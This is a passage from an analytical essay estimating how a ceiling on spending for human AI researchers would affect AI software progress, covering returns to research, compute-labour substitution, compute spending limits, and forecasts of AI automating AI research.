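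Longer education is no substitute because, as Jones points out, each generation has to repeat the same years of schooling. It also temporarily reduces the number of researchers by delaying the start of their careers. Population growth will not help for much longer either. The UN expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion, only a quarter above today's. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if growth depends on the number of researchers in this way, then over the long run economies should not be able to grow much faster than populations have, which fits the historical record.

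### A range for the ceiling

A reasonable central estimate is that spending on human research into AI software will stop growing faster than the rest of the economy when it reaches about 0.6% of world output, or $600 billion a year at today's prices. This is ten times the current total pay of everyone working in AI research, one and a half times what the world spends on all software research, and about 30% of all research spending. The world could reach this level by shifting 0.3% of output from other research to AI software and raising total research spending from 2% to 2.3% of output.

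The low end of the range is 0.2% of world GDP, or a tenth of today's research spending. This is plausible if investors lose patience with AI, or if they still believe in it but prefer to buy chips. The high end is 2%. For AI to take that much without reducing other research, the world would have to double its research spending to 4% of GDP, which is still below South Korea's share. Governments would probably have to treat AI as they treated defence in the 1960s, and believe that a shortage of researchers was holding them back.

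The number of people grows less than the money because some of the extra spending goes into higher pay. The table assumes that this share is 30%, in line with Goolsbee's figures, and applies it to growth rates (the logarithms of the increases) because the increases are so large. It also assumes that newcomers are on average half as productive as people already in AI research, so "effective researchers" are counted in equivalents of today's AI researchers. The last column applies a parallelisation penalty of λ = 0.75.

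| Ceiling | Spending per year | Increase in spending | People | Effective researchers | Increase in yearly research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of output | $200 billion | 3.3-fold | 460,000 | 330,000 | 1.5-fold |
| 0.6% of output | $600 billion | 10-fold | 1 million | 600,000 | 2.3-fold |
| 2% of output | $2 trillion | 33-fold | 2.3 million | 1.3 million | 4-fold |

The central case needs 8% of the world's current researchers, or more than a third of those in software, which is demanding but not absurd. The average cost per person doubles to $600,000. In the high case, AI research employs almost a fifth of all researchers at an average cost of about $860,000 each. That would be hard within a decade, though easier if the world's research workforce kept growing.

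These estimates depend heavily on how good the newcomers are. If they were as good as existing researchers, the central case would have 1 million effective researchers instead of 600,000, and yearly research effort would rise 3.3-fold instead of 2.3-fold. If they were a quarter as good, it would have 400,000 effective researchers, and effort would rise 1.7-fold. Goolsbee's percentage is also uncertain, because he studied government budget changes much smaller than a tenfold increase. A larger share might go into pay once companies had hired the people who were easiest to retrain.

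These limits apply to AI research as a whole. Even if the total stopped rising, the leading laboratories could keep growing for several years by hiring from the rest of the field, and those recruits would be more productive than people from outside AI. Across the whole field, however, a shortage of good researchers could slow the growth of human research input well before a shortage of money does, because in the central case spending can rise another tenfold while the number of effective researchers can only triple.

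## How much progress has each increase in research effort bought?

Human research into AI software can probably still grow several-fold before it reaches a ceiling. How much that growth would improve the software depends on r, the returns to software research.

Analysts estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of cumulative research input. If each year algorithms become 50% more efficient while cumulative input grows 25%, r is 2.

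Few fields have a record of all the research ever done in them, so analysts usually divide by the growth of annual input instead of cumulative input. The two growth rates match only if annual input has grown steadily for a long time. If growth has recently sped up, cumulative input grows more slowly than annual input, and the estimate of r is too low. In a very young field, each year's work adds a lot to a small total, so cumulative input grows faster than annual input and the estimate is too high.

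### Davidson's estimate from image recognition

Davidson's central value of 1.25 starts from OpenAI researchers' measurement of how much computation it took to train a system as accurate as AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold by 2019, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote for the research nonprofit Forethought. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, a growth rate of 52% a year.

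*Takeoff speeds report* takes its measure of research input from Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation. Besiroglu counted the people publishing in three areas of machine learning and weighted them by scientists' average pay in each country. Between 2012 and 2020, this measure grew after inflation by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs (networks of linked items). Dividing 52% by the 20% for computer vision gives 2.6, which Davidson rounds to 2.5.

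He then halved this figure, following Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Image recognition researchers can use a standard test to check quickly whether an idea works, and Cotra expected slower progress on something nobody has built before, such as AGI. Davidson adds that people may tend to measure progress in the areas where it is fastest. But he also notes that some new algorithms save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, which is a reason not to halve the figure.

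The halving is a judgement, and Davidson's range of 0.8 to 5 reflects his uncertainty. The halving also matters a good deal to his forecasts, since r = 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years.

### Falling research productivity in other fields

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with progress across a range of industries, products and firms. They found that new ideas were getting harder to find in every case they examined. Research effort had risen substantially, while research productivity, the rate of progress per researcher, had fallen sharply.

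Their best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity is falling by about 6.8% a year.

Returns to research can be high even when research productivity is falling. Chip density doubled every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. If the number of researchers grew 6.8% a year, each doubling of research produced about five doublings in chip density, so r was about 5. That is close to Davidson's separate estimate of 5.2 for the graphics chips used in AI. However, research had to keep growing to sustain the pace.

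Bloom and colleagues say that exponential growth comes from large increases in research effort that offset its declining productivity. If the number of chip researchers had grown 6.8% a year until the early 1970s and then stopped growing, then with r at 5.1, density would have doubled about ten times over the next 42 years instead of 21. Chips would have become about a thousand times as dense, rather than two million times, and by the end each doubling would have taken more than seven years.

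Returns can also change as a technology matures. *Takeoff speeds report* finds that r for computer hardware was about 7.1 between 1970 and 2008 but only 4.3 between 2008 and 2018. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is about 0.32. The value for AI software seems to lie between those for hardware and the whole economy.

### Five kinds of software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared several ways of estimating returns and applied them to five kinds of software. Their figure for returns includes the parallelisation penalty, so it corresponds to r × λ and equals r only if there is no penalty.

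The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Erdil and colleagues converted improvements in its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into savings in computation, and measured research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew 55% a year and daily testing grew 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4. A statistical model fitted to 255 observations gives only 0.82.

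The difference arises because Stockfish started with little accumulated research, so its cumulative input grew faster than its annual input. In the fitted model, after allowing for the parallelisation penalty, cumulative input grew about 26% a year and annual input 9%. Dividing by the growth of annual input therefore makes returns look almost three times as high as they were.

Stockfish also provides a rare separate estimate of the penalty. The fitted λ is 0.39, so doubling the amount of testing speeds up progress by only 31%. This penalty is heavier than the one implied by the previous section's λ of 0.75. But the input here is tests run on computers, so the result is weak evidence about how well extra people would work together.

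The researchers had only one average rate of progress for each of the other four kinds of software. They counted the people who had written relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of publications, and started from a very wide range of possible returns, from 0.03 to 37. They then calculated how far that one rate narrowed the range.

| Software | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Estimated returns | 90% range | Simple division |
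|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 15 months | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 |
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |

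The Stockfish range is calculated from the standard error of 0.15. The highest estimate, for logic solvers, rests on the weakest evidence. Erdil and colleagues inferred its two-year doubling time rather than measuring it directly. They assumed that hardware efficiency had doubled every two years and relied on another team's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Image recognition appears in both this study and Davidson's, with very different inputs. Davidson used efficiency growth of 52% a year and input growth of 20%. The doubling time of nine months in the table is equivalent to 92% a year, and the simple-division figure implies that the number of authors grew about 64% a year. Combining either measure of progress with either measure of input gives four values of r:

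| | Input grows 20% a year | Input grows 64% a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency grows 52% a year** | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| **Efficiency grows 92% a year** | 4.6 | 1.4 |

These values span almost all of Davidson's range, even though they describe a single field over roughly the same decade. The input figures differ partly because Erdil and colleagues counted only papers that also concerned deep learning, the kind of AI that AlexNet made popular, and few people worked on deep learning in 2012. The efficiency figures differ because OpenAI held performance fixed at AlexNet's level, while the faster estimate averages over many levels of performance.

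### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought's paper with the AlexNet figures puts r at roughly 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if computing hardware stops growing. Forethought's 2025 sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives a median estimate of 1.2. It starts from the estimate for image recognition and adjusts it five times.

| Step | Reason | r afterwards |
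|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Starting point | 1.4 |
| More capable AI | Efficient training also allows smarter systems, which do better research | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training | Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools add further gains | 4 |
| No growth in experiment compute | Researchers can no longer run ever more experiments | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | Researchers lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale | 1.7 |
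| Less room for improvement | Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

There is evidence for some of these steps. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7 to account for more capable AI, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so the authors chose 2. To account for the scale of hardware, they multiplied by 9/16, the ratio between the two doubling times for image recognition. The last step assumes that software can still improve by a factor of about ten billion, that r falls steadily to zero along the way, and that software will have improved a thousandfold by 2030.

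Other steps are closer to guesses, and the errors multiply. The authors give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, or from a third of the median to three times the median.

The median of 1.2 is also Forethought's estimate for a different situation, in which AI has taken over research and the supply of computation has stopped growing. If companies keep buying chips while human research levels off, the two hardware adjustments no longer apply. The adjustment for more capable AI doesn't apply either if software progress is measured only by the computation needed for a given result. The other two adjustments raise 1.4 to about 2, then reduce it by 30% to 1.4, which is still close to Davidson's 1.25.

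### How fast are algorithms improving now?

Measurements for language models are more relevant to current AI than those for image recognition or chess. Cunningham and colleagues collected several in September 2026. The last column below divides each one by the growth in research input, using their estimate that research input has recently tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Continuous growth rate | r |
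|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5-fold | 41% | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 92% | 0.8 |
| Initial training of language models in general | 3-fold | 110% | 1.0 |
| All software improvements (2025 estimate) | 3.5-fold | 125% | 1.1 |
| All software improvements (2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 230% | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold rate, so their estimate of r is 1. Epoch AI's original analysis, which covered 2012 to 2023, was imprecise. Forethought gives the analysis's 95% range for the doubling time as 5 to 14 months, which would put r between about 0.5 and 1.5 with the same input.

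The tenfold rate is the most recent, and using it would double r. It includes improvements made after the initial training, which have become more important. But AI has started to do a meaningful share of the research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation spent running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Total research effort is therefore growing faster than human input, and dividing the latest rates of progress by the growth in human input alone will make returns look too high.

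The threefold growth in research input combines staff numbers at leading laboratories, which have doubled or tripled each year, and computation for experiments, which has roughly tripled. If staff were the only input that mattered and only doubled each year, threefold progress would imply r = 1.6 rather than 1.

### How far can these estimates be trusted?

The number of authors is a poor measure of research input. Someone who contributes to one paper counts as much as someone who works on algorithms all year, and a student counts as much as an experienced scientist. If newcomers are less productive than the people already in a field, effective input has grown more slowly than the author count, and the true r is higher. But the leading laboratories publish little of their recent work, so author counts may miss the fastest-growing part of the field, which would make the true r lower.

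Deciding whose work to count is also hard. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but they couldn't construct a measure that covered all the research behind it, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. AI software has the same problem. Methods from mathematics, chip design and other software contribute to it, and no count of AI authors includes the people who developed those methods.

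The choice of benchmark can matter even more. According to Forethought, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition, every four to six months in translation, and every 25 days in the video game Dota. The growth rate for Dota is almost 20 times that for image recognition, so if research input grew equally in both, the estimates of r would also differ by a factor of almost 20. The Dota figure covers only a short period, when researchers were probably making the easiest improvements. Forethought also cites a broader survey of algorithms, which found that almost half of the types it examined had barely improved over several decades.

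Statistical methods can't easily solve these problems, because research input and progress usually both grow smoothly. Almost anything else that grew smoothly over the same years, such as computing power, would seem to explain the progress equally well. In the American data that Bloom and colleagues used, the correlation between research input and productivity is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, with a correlation this high, 67 years of data are only about as useful as three years would otherwise be for separating the parallelisation penalty from the growing difficulty of research.

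The American productivity data do not rule out that the measured research had no effect. If it had none, a relationship at least as strong as the one in the data would appear by chance about 13% of the time. For Stockfish the figure is 0.4%, which is much stronger evidence that research has an effect. But people also move into fields that are already progressing quickly, so these relationships may partly reflect progress attracting research effort.

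It is hard to believe that research effort has no effect on AI software, since people have devised nearly all the improvements so far, but this judgment rests more on common sense than on the statistics. If effort had no effect, a ceiling on it would not slow progress.

Despite these problems, 1.25 remains a reasonable central value for r. It lies between the estimate of 1.4 from image recognition and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 1. Values from 0.5 to 4 are plausible.

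### What a higher r would mean at the ceiling

The higher the returns to research (r), the more a given increase in research improves software. When cumulative research input grows tenfold, software becomes about 6 times as good if r is 0.8, 18 times as good if r is 1.25, and 316 times as good if r is 2.5.

In the earlier calculations, the proportional slowdown at a ceiling is the same for every r if research was growing at the same rate beforehand. But for a given measured rate of software progress, a lower r means that research input must have grown faster, which makes the slowdown at the ceiling sharper. The table divides the threefold yearly improvement in language models by three possible growth rates for human research. The fastest corresponds to staff numbers tripling every year, and the other two are the earlier estimates for researchers at all the leading laboratories (40%) and for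 spending on people across AI research (25%). After the ceiling, input grows 3% a year.

| Growth of human research before the ceiling | Implied r | Software doubling time at the ceiling | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 1.0 | 7.6 months | 6.5 years |
| 40% | 2.75 | 7.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 25% | 4.4 | 7.6 months | 1.8 years |

A forecaster who combines a high r from one row with fast past growth from another assumes much faster software progress than anyone has measured. All three values of r are also calculated as if people produced all of that progress. Experiment compute roughly tripled every year over the same period, so the two higher values probably include progress that came from computing power.

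## Can computing power replace growth in the number of researchers?

Human research and the computing power used for experiments have both grown quickly. How much a limit on human research would slow progress depends on which of the two produced past improvements in software. If those improvements came mainly from running more experiments, progress can continue for as long as companies keep buying chips, but if they came mainly from researchers, progress will slow once the number of researchers stops growing quickly, no matter how many chips companies have.

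### Why past growth fits both answers

In recent years, AI software has improved perhaps three- to fourfold a year, while the hardware developers use has grown about fourfold a year and effective human labour about 1.6-fold. The labour figure is based on an assumed doubling of the workforce each year, after allowing for less productive newcomers, and a parallelisation penalty of λ = 0.7 (2^0.7 ≈ 1.6).

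A simple formula for combining the two inputs is

research effort = C^a × L^(1−a),

where C is experiment compute, L is labour, and a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function, and its elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. The growth of research effort is then a weighted average of the growth of compute and the growth of labour, and dividing the growth of software by it gives r.

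The table does this for four weights, with software improving 3.5-fold a year. The last column shows how fast software would eventually improve if the number of researchers grew only 3% a year while compute still quadrupled.

| Weight on compute | Growth of research effort | Implied r | Yearly improvement after a ceiling on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 2.7 | 1.06-fold |
| 0.4 | 84% | 1.5 | 2.3-fold |
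| 0.67 | 108% | 1.2 | 2.9-fold |
| 1 | 139% | 0.9 | 3.5-fold |

All four rows fit the past equally well but predict very different futures. Steady growth gives only one equation for two unknowns, r and the weight on compute. Data could separate the two unknowns only if the number of researchers and the amount of compute had changed pace at different times, but companies have mostly expanded both together.

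Researchers can guess the weight by imagining that they had a tenth of their current compute. If they would work 2.5 times more slowly, the weight is about 0.4, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5. If they would work three times more slowly, it is about 0.48. But few researchers at leading laboratories have worked with so little compute for long.

### Weighting each input by its cost

Cunningham and colleagues infer the weights from what companies spend. In their method, research effort grows at the rate

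g = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K,

where the three terms cover human labour (L), experiment compute (E) and the inference compute that runs AI researchers (K). Each g on the right is the growth rate of one input, and each S is that input's share of research spending.

If companies try to get the most research for their money, the shares they spend on researchers and compute can serve as weights, even if we don't know how the companies combine the two. Such a company would shift money between researchers and compute until another dollar achieved the same amount on either. Suppose it then spends $20 million on researchers and $80 million on compute. Adding 1% more researchers would cost $0.2 million and adding 1% more compute would cost $0.8 million, so the extra compute would add four times as much research effort. If 1% more of both adds 1% to effort, compute accounts for 0.8 percentage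 points of that and researchers for 0.2.

Suppose the labour share is 20% and a ceiling cuts the growth of human research from 25% a year to 3%. The growth of research effort then falls by 4.4 percentage points (0.2 × 22). If compute makes up the other 80% and triples every year, effort grows 88.6% a year instead of 93%. At r = 1, software's doubling time would eventually rise only slightly, from 8.9 months to 9.4.

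A 20% labour share is plausible, but no laboratory publishes the figure. If half of Anthropic's staff work on AI software, a 20% share implies that the company uses about a third of its compute for research. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute takes 59% to 75% of OpenAI's research spending, which leaves 25% to 41% for people. At a labour share of one third, the ceiling would reduce the growth of research effort by 7.3 percentage points.

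Whitfill and colleagues use similar weights in the appendix that adds labour to their forecasting model. They find that halving compute growth would cut the growth of AI's time horizon by about 45%, rather than 50% as in their main model. However, they give labour a weight of two thirds, whereas the estimate they cite from Ho and Whitfill gives that weight to compute. If the weights are corrected to match that estimate and compute grows 130% a year, the cut is about 47%. Reducing staff growth from 47% a year to 3% would cut the growth of the time horizon by only about 6%, partly because compute also contributes directly through larger training runs.

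Spending shares are a less reliable measure of an input's importance when companies can't buy everything they want. A laboratory waiting for chips would gain more from another chip than the chip costs, so its spending understates the importance of compute. Companies can also misjudge what they need, in which case the shares reflect only the companies' beliefs.

An input that takes a small share of spending can still matter if it grows fast enough. If inference for AI researchers took only 5% of research spending but grew tenfold a year, it would add 11.5 points to the growth of effort, more than twice what people add in the example above. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share. Their own calculation avoids the need for weights by assuming that labour and experiment compute both triple every year, so any weighting gives the same average.

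### Can laboratories swap people for compute?

Spending shares describe the effect of small changes in compute or the number of researchers. After years under a ceiling on human investment, compute would have grown enormously relative to the number of researchers, and the effect on research would depend on the elasticity of substitution between the two. The table starts with compute at 80% of research spending and shows the factor by which research effort increases when one input grows and the other stays fixed.

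| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | 10 times the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 7.7 | 71 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 0.83 | 5.7 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can never rise more than fivefold without more people. Labour's weight also changes as compute grows. A tenfold increase in compute would raise it from 20% to 71%, and the loss from the ceiling would grow from 4.4 percentage points a year to almost 16. At an elasticity of 2.58, the same increase would reduce labour's weight to 6%.

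In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, compute and chip rental prices. The more a company raises its compute per employee when chips become cheaper, the higher the elasticity.

Whitfill and Wu's simplest model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make a limit on the number of researchers easy to overcome. But it treats a given amount of compute as equally useful at any time, and researchers may need larger experiments as the best AI models grow. They therefore also tried a model that measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory,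 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other.

The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive relative to them because training runs grew so fast. Companies devoted more of their research budgets to compute as it became cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. But they also spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as frontier-sized ones became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't use researchers instead.

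Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same every year, so the data can't be used to estimate how companies change that number when prices change. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticities, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

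The near-zero elasticity also means that people could barely replace frontier-sized experiments. If the number of those experiments never grew, research effort would have hardly increased during a decade of rapid progress, which would be odd.

Even if people and compute are strong complements, a limit on the number of researchers doesn't necessarily slow progress. If a laboratory has more good ideas than it has compute to test, additional researchers would achieve little. The limit starts to matter only when people become scarcer than compute. That would happen fairly soon if researchers mainly need more compute, since compute is growing much faster than staff, but it might never happen if they need frontier-sized experiments and those keep getting larger.

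Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the reverse case, in which labour is unlimited and compute is fixed. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, software progress would speed up at most about 30-fold. That figure implies roughly equal weights on labour and compute. If compute had a weight of 80%, the limit would be about threefold. Forethought also quotes an Epoch AI blog post in which Epoch's researchers said they knew of no good estimate of how strongly labour and compute complement each other.

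Experiments inside a laboratory could measure how well compute substitutes for researchers. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both staff and compute, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be cheap, and even rough answers from several laboratories would be more informative than the existing price data.

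### Did larger training runs produce the gains?

Compute may also have contributed in a way none of these calculations include. Some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, so measured algorithmic progress can continue without new ideas as long as training runs grow.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most individual component improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their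 separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements brought the total to about 76 times, far below the estimated 22,000.

The researchers then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading earlier design, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend continued to the size of 2023 training runs, the LSTM would need about 350 times as much compute as an early transformer.

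The other large gain came from a better rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, for dividing compute between model size and training data. It barely reduced the compute needed for small runs but cut it 3.7-fold at 2023 scale. Measured in doublings, the new design and the new rule together account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

On this account, developers got much of their measured progress by applying a few existing ideas at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of identical modern transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with a standard transformer. Limiting the number of researchers would not slow this kind of progress, but limiting training runs would.

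People still had to invent the transformer, and if progress depends on a few such ideas, a smaller research workforce would probably take longer to find the next one. More compute can extend the gains from an old idea without producing a new one, though it may help researchers recognise a new idea. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test.

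The evidence for these scale effects is limited. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, and the researchers extended the trend to 2023 training runs that used about 100,000 times more. The earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributed about 20% of the gains to the transformer, compared with 72% in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With less compute, they might have looked for different ones.

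Better training data is a rival explanation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data quality and scale-dependent algorithms both matter. It notes that AI improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute by learning from the larger model's outputs.

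If data is the main source of progress, estimates of human research input may leave out many of the people responsible. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025, and much of this work depends on people who write and check examples. Laboratories pay for their work outside their own payrolls. A limit on the number of researchers might therefore matter less than a shortage of experts willing to write training material, at least until AI can write it.

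Compute probably accounts for more than half of past progress. Its share of research spending suggests this, and the scale effects suggest that it contributed even more than that share implies. The elasticity is much less certain, so compute could make up for slower growth in human research for a few years but perhaps not for decades.

### Spending on compute has a ceiling too

Compute can replace growth in human research only while compute keeps growing quickly, and companies already spend far more on it than on researchers. The market research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to make capital investments of $957 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). That is 106% more than in 2025, almost 1% of world output, and about 16 times the total pay of everyone in AI research. Some of the money pays for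 things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the total leaves out other companies that build AI data centres.

The four largest American spenders invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). In the same quarter, US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP, compared with a steady average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024 (Klein, 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*).

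Davidson's model caps worldwide spending on compute at 10% of output, and the central estimate of the cap on spending on human research is 0.6%. Each is now at about a tenth of its cap, so whichever grows faster will reach its cap first. The table assumes that the economy grows 3% a year.

| Kind of spending | Share of output now | Ceiling | Growth per year | Years to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
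| Compute, at the 2026 growth rate | 0.96% | 10% | 72% | 3.4 |
| Compute, at the rate forecast for 2027 | 0.96% | 10% | 45% | 5.6 |
| Human research | 0.06% | 0.6% | 25% | 10.5 |
| Human research, faster growth | 0.06% | 0.6% | 40% | 6.2 |

Compute will therefore probably reach its ceiling first, around 2030 to 2032. It could do so sooner, since 10% of world output is an enormous amount to spend on one technology. If the ceiling were 3%, spending would reach it in less than three years even at the slower growth rate. Physical and political obstacles could also limit spending. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year.

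A lower ceiling on compute spending would probably mean a lower ceiling on spending on human researchers. If companies kept paying researchers about 9% of what they spend on compute, as Anthropic appears to do, limiting compute spending to 3% of output would limit researchers' pay to less than 0.3% of output.

Individual laboratories could escape the limit for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Both are growing faster than the cloud companies' total spending. Laboratories could also shift chips from serving customers to research, though they would give up revenue.

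Compute would keep growing after the ceiling is reached, because chips keep improving. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months, which is 92% growth a year. Subtracting the 72% growth in spending leaves about 20% a year from cheaper computation. This figure is rough because the two sources cover different sets of companies and shortages have recently raised prices. At the ceiling, with spending growing 3% a year, compute would grow about 23% a year.

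The last table compares the two ceilings, with labour at 20% of research spending, experiment compute tripling every year beforehand, and r = 1.

| Which ceiling applies | Growth of human research | Growth of compute | Growth of research effort | Eventual doubling time of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 110% | 93% | 8.9 months |
| People only | 3% | 110% | 88.6% | 9.4 months |
| Compute only | 25% | 23% | 23.4% | 3 years |
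| Both | 3% | 23% | 19% | 3.6 years |

The ceiling on compute reduces the growth of research effort by about 70 points, compared with 4.4 for the ceiling on people. Labour would need a weight of about 80%, rather than 20%, for the two ceilings to reduce growth equally. The slowdown would also be abrupt, with about half the fall in software's growth rate coming within a year, because research effort had been nearly doubling every nine months.

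The limit on human research matters more once compute growth has slowed. While compute triples every year, losing the extra growth in human research reduces the growth of research effort by only about 5%. After compute reaches its own limit, the same loss reduces the remaining growth by almost 20%.

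## Would the ceiling be reached before AI can do the research?

If current forecasts are roughly right, AI will probably be able to do the research before the ceiling is reached. Spending on human research into AI is likely to reach its ceiling in the 2030s, while most forecasts from late 2026 have AI taking over much of the research by about 2028. The ceiling would come first only if it is very low or if AI takes much longer than these forecasters expect.

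### When would spending reach the ceiling?

The table uses the earlier formula for the time until spending reaches the ceiling. The starting values for annual spending on people are $20 billion at the leading laboratories, $60 billion in all AI research and $400 billion in all software research. World output is $100 trillion and grows 3% a year.

| Definition of the field | Growth of spending | Years to 0.1% of output | Years to 1% | Years to 3% |
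|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI laboratories | 25% | 7.3 | 17.8 | 22.8 |
| Leading AI laboratories | 60% | 2.8 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| All AI research | 25% | 2.3 | 12.8 | 17.8 |
| All AI research | 60% | 0.9 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| All software research | 25% | already passed | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| All software research | 60% | already passed | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Some of these combinations are unrealistic. Spending on all software research is growing about 10% a year, so it will not reach 1% of output in 1.6 years. If the leading laboratories spent 3% of output on their own researchers, they would be spending more than the world now spends on all research and development. Errors in the starting figure matter less. If spending on AI research were $50 billion a year instead of $60 billion, it would reach 1% of output in 13.6 years instead of 12.8 with 25% annual growth, and in 5.3 years instead of 4.9 with 60% growth.

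The rows for all AI research are the most useful, because the range given earlier for the ceiling applies to that field. Spending would reach the central estimate of the ceiling, 0.6% of output, in 2037 if it grew 25% a year, and around the end of 2030 if it grew 60%. To reach it by 2030, the whole field would have to grow as fast as the leading laboratories, and about 800,000 programmers and scientists would have to become AI researchers in four years. At 40% growth, which is still fast, spending would reach the ceiling in early 2033.

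### When do forecasters expect AI to do the research?

Some forecasters predict when AI will finish a long software task on its own, and others predict when a company could do without human researchers. Only the second milestone would end the need for human research input.

The late-2025 forecast by Whitfill and colleagues predicted that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks in 2029, or in 2033 if growth in computation slowed. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, has since found that AI's time horizon was doubling about every 3.5 months in recent models, compared with seven months on the older trend. The measure covers only coding tasks, which get a disproportionate share of the laboratories' attention.

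*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, from spring 2026, mentions time horizons of 12 or 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours, AI's time horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in spring 2027 at the faster rate and spring 2028 at the slower one. It would reach a working year (2,000 hours) in spring 2028 or spring 2030. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues got similar dates from tentative extrapolations. They expected AI to automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and thought people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years.

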